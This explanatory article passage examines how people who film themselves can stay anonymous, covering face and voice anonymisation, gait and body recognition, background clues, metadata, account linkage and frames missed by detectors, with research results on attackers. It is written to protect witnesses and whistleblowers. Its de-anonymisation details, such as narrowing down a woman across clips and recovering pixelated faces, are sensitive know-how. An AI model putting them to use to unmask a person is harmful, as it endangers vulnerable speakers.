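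Networks trained on pairs of altered and original faces do much better than that, because a blurred or weakly altered face still contains information about the original. Their mistakes are just as hard to spot in the picture, though. In the GAN-Invert tests, about one restored RiDDLE face in five did not lead to the right person. A search that always returns its closest matches will produce a name whether or not the restored face is right, so a weak filter can expose the speaker or, if the restoration is wrong, a stranger.

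### Leaving the face out of the recording

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that trains people to film abuses, complained in its 2011 report *Cameras Everywhere* that no video-sharing site let users blur faces. YouTube added a blurring tool the following year. WITNESS also teaches interviewers to hide the speaker while filming, for example by lighting them from behind so that only a silhouette shows, or by pointing the camera at their hands.

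Reversal cannot recover a face that the camera never recorded, and the police will find no unaltered original if they seize the phone. Filming out of focus, another common technique, is less safe, because a badly focused lens blurs the picture in much the same way as software. Filming only the hands or a silhouette hides the speaker's expression, but a witness who could be killed for speaking may accept that loss.

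## What else in a video identifies a person?

Someone who knows a witness filmed in silhouette may recognise her voice within a sentence. Filters that keep the speaker's expression leave many more identifying details. The 2019 filter redraws only the area inside the facial landmarks, so the speaker's hair, clothes, build, living room and voice stay exactly as the phone recorded them. A face search can't use these details, but people and other software can.

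### Voice

Speaker recognition works much like face recognition. A network turns each recording into an embedding, and software compares the embeddings of two recordings. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the match threshold is set so that the software wrongly matches different speakers as often as it fails to match the same speaker. At 50%, the software does no better than chance, which is the best result for someone who wants to hide their identity.

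*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026), a report on a 2024 contest between voice anonymisation systems, gives an equal error rate of 4.6% for unprotected speech. Software with that error rate would be of little use for searching the web, because it would return about 46,000 wrong matches from a million voices, but it would return only about one from 20 colleagues. Voice is therefore most dangerous for people whose pursuers already have a short list of suspects, such as whistleblowers.

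The contest's systems changed the voice but kept the words. One approach is to transcribe the speech and have a synthetic voice read the text, so none of the original sound remains. Another is to convert the sound itself, which keeps more of the emotion. The organisers tested each system with an adaptive attacker, a recogniser trained on that system's output. Arefeen, Miao and colleagues then built a stronger attacker in *DAST* (2026). The table gives the results for three systems, two of which were tested against both attackers. A higher error rate means better protection.

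| Speech | Error rate, 2024 attacker | Error rate, 2026 attacker | Emotion recognised correctly | Words transcribed wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 4.6% | not tested | 71% | 1.9% |
| Transcribed and read by a synthetic voice | 49.5% | not tested | 31% | 3.8% |
| Random choice between a synthetic voice and voice conversion | 41.3% | 25.9% | 47% | 3.2% |
| Sound converted by a neural audio codec | 40.4% | 7.0% | 61% | 3.2% |

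The codec system looked like the best compromise in 2024 because it hid the speaker well and kept most of the emotion. But the new attacker's error rate on speech from this system was close to its error rate on unprotected speech. Arefeen and colleagues think this is because their training data included similar conversion methods.

They trained their attacker on ordinary speech, then on 2.6 million recordings altered by eight voice-conversion programs, and finally on the output of the system under attack. Even without the last step, the attacker's error rates against seven anonymisation systems were between 8% and 30%. An attacker may therefore not need to know which voice tool a speaker used. Face alterations are less vulnerable to this kind of attack, since the networks Todt and colleagues trained to reverse one method did much worse on others.

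Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, had concluded that the best systems still gave "moderate protection", with error rates above 25%. Only one of the same seven systems stayed above that level against the 2026 attacker. The contest organisers have since made their test harder by specifying, in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 challenge evaluation plan* (2026), an attacker that also learns from large amounts of converted speech. Error rates from the new contest can't be compared directly with the old ones, according to *LiveAnon* (2026), a paper on anonymising live speech.

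The main privacy tests used clean recordings of 40 people reading audiobooks. Phone clips are noisier, which should make an attack harder, but people talking freely also choose their own words, which can help identify them. *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization* (2026) found that combining several recordings makes an attack stronger, and concluded that wording and speech rhythm need protection too. Someone who posts every week gives an attacker many samples of their wording and speech rhythm.

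Average error rates are also a poor guide to one person's risk. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (Dufour, Magron and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly 5,000 speakers and found that they tended to be either easy or hard to re-identify, with few in between. Which speakers were easy to re-identify depended on the anonymisation system and the attacker, so people can't easily find out in advance how well they will be protected. An altered voice may also keep its accent, which narrows the search for the speaker. *Beyond EER* (2026) included accent in its tests and found no system that was best on every measure.

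The synthetic voice is the safest option in the table, although the attacker contest did not include it. It is also the most damaging to the message. Software trying to recognise which of four emotions the speaker was expressing was right 31% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and it almost never recognised sadness. A patient describing a depressive episode could have a new face that still shows her distress and a voice that doesn't. The synthetic voice also doesn't keep the speaker's timing, so the sound would no longer match her lips unless someone adjusted it.

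### Body, clothes and movement

*FusionAgent* (2026) describes two ways software can recognise people without relying on the face. Gait recognition uses the way a body moves and is meant to ignore clothing. Person re-identification uses the whole appearance, including clothes and hair, to match a person across footage from different cameras.

In *Generative Video Anonymization* (2026), Chen, Thaqi and colleagues tested both on 50 clips of people. They used pictures of each person from the first part of the original clip to search for that person in the last part of all the altered clips. Guessing would be right about 2% of the time. The last column gives the similarity between an action-recognition network's outputs for the original and altered clips, a rough measure of whether the person still seems to be doing the same thing.

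| Alteration | Found by whole appearance | Found by face | Found by gait | Action similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 98.4% | 83.0% | – |
| New face only (DeepPrivacy2) | 97.5% | 22.4% | 76.6% | 86% |
| Whole person blurred | 78.7% | 68.2% | 61.7% | 56% |
| Whole person replaced (MOSAIC) | 24.5% | 4.9% | 42.6% | 61% |
| Whole person painted grey | 6.1% | 4.1% | 21.3% | 45% |

Replacing the face did not reduce recognition by whole appearance. The rise from 95.0% to 97.5% amounts to about one clip and is probably noise.

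These numbers exaggerate the danger for someone who posts a clip on one day and appears in a staff photo on another, because the two parts of each clip normally showed the same clothes and the same place. In a second set of videos, filmed with camera glasses in a Vienna museum, the software found people in unaltered footage 100% of the time when it could use the same moment, but only 29.4% of the time at a later moment. Body recognition also relies partly on the face. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) found that networks trained to recognise bodies became less accurate when the researchers obscured the faces.

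Body shape can help an attacker even if it identifies nobody by itself. *Unconstrained Body Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) points out that it can support or rule out an uncertain face match. The 2019 filter left all six celebrities in the top 15% of 54,000 people, and an attacker who could also judge the speaker's build might rule out many of the others in that group.

MOSAIC, a system by Chen and colleagues, replaces the whole person. It paints each person in the clip grey, and a video generator fills the grey shape with somebody of a different age, build, skin tone and outfit. This hid people much better than replacing only the face, but gait recognition still identified 42.6% of them. Gait software works from movement, which the filter has to keep so that viewers see the same action. The body's outline also survives, which is probably why gait software could recognise even the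 grey shapes 21.3% of the time. StablePrivacy, by Bharadwaj and colleagues, had the same problem, though it roughly halved the success of gait recognition.

Whole-body replacement suits footage of a street or a hospital corridor, but it's a poor choice for a video of a patient talking about pain. MOSAIC's generator receives only an outline and a text description of the person, so it has to invent the expression and lip movements. It also generates at most 81 frames at a time, so a one-minute clip at 30 frames a second would take 23 passes. *ReGenHuman* (2026), which presents another whole-body method, notes that the full-body version of DeepPrivacy2, an older tool, gives inconsistent results from frame to frame.

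Most people who film themselves can simply sit down, which hides their gait, and wear plain clothes that they have never worn in a public photo. Their gestures may still help identify them. Abbas and Di Pietro (2022), in *Sanitization of Visual Multimedia Content*, describe an experiment in which jumping on the spot and waving one hand revealed more about who people were than walking or running did.

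### People who know the speaker

Friends and relatives need much less information than a face search does, because they are choosing among people they already know. In *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video* (1999), the psychologist Mike Burton and colleagues showed people security footage of university lecturers. Students who knew the lecturers recognised them very well despite the bad picture, while people who didn't, including police officers, did poorly. When the researchers hid the lecturers' heads, they became much harder to recognise, but hiding their bodies or gait made little difference.

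This suggests that even viewers who know a person rely mostly on the face when they can see it, which is encouraging for face replacement. But the students heard no voices in the footage, and hiding the head also hid the hair, which face filters usually leave unchanged.

Gafni and colleagues accept that viewers can often recognise familiar people without the face. They therefore tested whether viewers could identify altered faces on people with similar hair, which was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the new face. But the test doesn't show whether the method would protect a woman hiding from her former husband, who would probably still recognise her by her hair, kitchen and voice in a clip.

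### The room, the file and the account

Abbas and Di Pietro list number plates, tattoos, house numbers and computer screens among the things editors need to hide before releasing footage. Anyone can pause a clip to read an envelope on a desk. The view from a window can also reveal the town. In *PIGEON* (2023), Lukas Haas and colleagues at Stanford trained a model to guess where Google Street View pictures were taken, and more than 40% of its guesses were within 25 kilometres of the true location. Indoor clips offer far fewer clues, but general-purpose chatbots can now attempt the same task with any photo.

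Speakers can avoid most of this by filming against a bare wall or replacing the background with a plain colour. How much a video loses depends on how much the setting matters. When Bharadwaj and colleagues blacked out everything except the people in a collection of sports and everyday videos, software's accuracy at naming the action fell from 81% to 64%. A patient describing her symptoms loses almost nothing without the background, but a tenant who wants to show the mould in his flat needs it as evidence.

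A video file can also contain metadata, such as the recording time, phone model and location coordinates. Large platforms usually remove the location from the public copy, but they receive it with the upload, and a file sent directly to a journalist may keep it. Deleting metadata before posting does not change the video's message.

The account is harder to clean up. Someone may have used the same username elsewhere, and some apps suggest accounts to people who have the owner's phone number in their contacts. The account also links all the clips, as using the same false face in each would, so viewers can combine small details from different clips. Suppose, with invented proportions, that one person in 15 in a town of 50,000 is a woman in her thirties. About 3,300 people then fit the first clip. A second clip mentions night shifts at the hospital, which might apply to one in 100 of them and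 leave 33. If a greyhound appears in the third and one person in 50 owns one, she is probably the only person left. Posting each clip from a new account would prevent this, but she would lose her audience every time.

An unaltered copy of the same footage can defeat face de-identification. A face filter changes only the face, so the altered clip and the original have the same background, gestures and timing, and an ordinary reverse image search might connect them. A speaker who posts a filtered clip can keep her original private, but she can do little about a friend who filmed the same speech from the next seat.

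### Frames the filter misses

Most face filters have to find a face before they can change it. If the detector finds nothing, simple software copies the frame unaltered. A one-minute clip at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames, so a detector that misses 1% of them leaves

$$1{,}800\times 0.01=18$$

frames with the real face, or 0.6 seconds in total. One clear frame may be enough for a search. Abbas and Di Pietro warn that a single detection error can destroy the protection of a whole video.

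If misses were independent, the detector could miss at most about one frame in 2,600 for the clip to have a 50% chance of containing no unprotected frames. Real misses cluster where the speaker turns away, covers her face or moves into bad light, so some clips will have none and others a long run. The missed frames also tend to be poor pictures for a recogniser, which gives the speaker some protection, but an attacker can use a better detector or crop the face by hand.

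Software that reuses earlier detections to save time can add to the misses, even if the speaker's head never leaves the box from the last detection. Suppose the detector runs on every tenth frame, or 180 times in the clip. If it fails 1% of the time and the software carries each failure forward, the speaker's face still shows in 18 frames on average, but in unbroken stretches of a third of a second. A child who walks into the shot just after a check may also stay unaltered for up to nine frames, whereas a detector running on every frame could catch the new face at once.

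Using detections from both sides of a gap is safer. When MOSAIC loses track of a person for up to 20 frames, it estimates their outline from the last detection before the gap and the first one after it. Without this step, recognition by whole appearance in the museum videos rose from 12.2% to 14.2%, and the three other recognisers tested improved by two to four points. The test had only 49 clips, so each difference amounts to one or two clips, though all four went the same way. A live stream can't use this method without a delay, because the software needs the later detection.

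A filter could also withhold any frame in which it found no face. Freezing the picture for those 18 frames while the sound continued would hide 0.6 seconds of the speaker's expression, which few viewers would notice unless it fell on an important moment.

Video also weakens pixelation, because the blocks shift across the face as the head moves. Abbas and Di Pietro describe a 2011 technique that combined many frames and, under certain conditions, completely recovered a pixelated face. Detecting faces more accurately wouldn't prevent this, but covering the face with a solid box or replacing it with an invented one would.

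Manual review catches many of the remaining mistakes. Abbas and Di Pietro call editing every frame by hand impractical for surveillance footage, but a speaker only has to check one clip. At a second per frame, a one-minute clip takes half an hour, which is manageable for a whistleblower but a lot of work for somebody who posts every day. A reviewer can also spot a reflection in a window or a name on a letter. The reviewer would also need to run the finished clip through recognition software, because looking at the frames won't show whether the software can still match the altered face.
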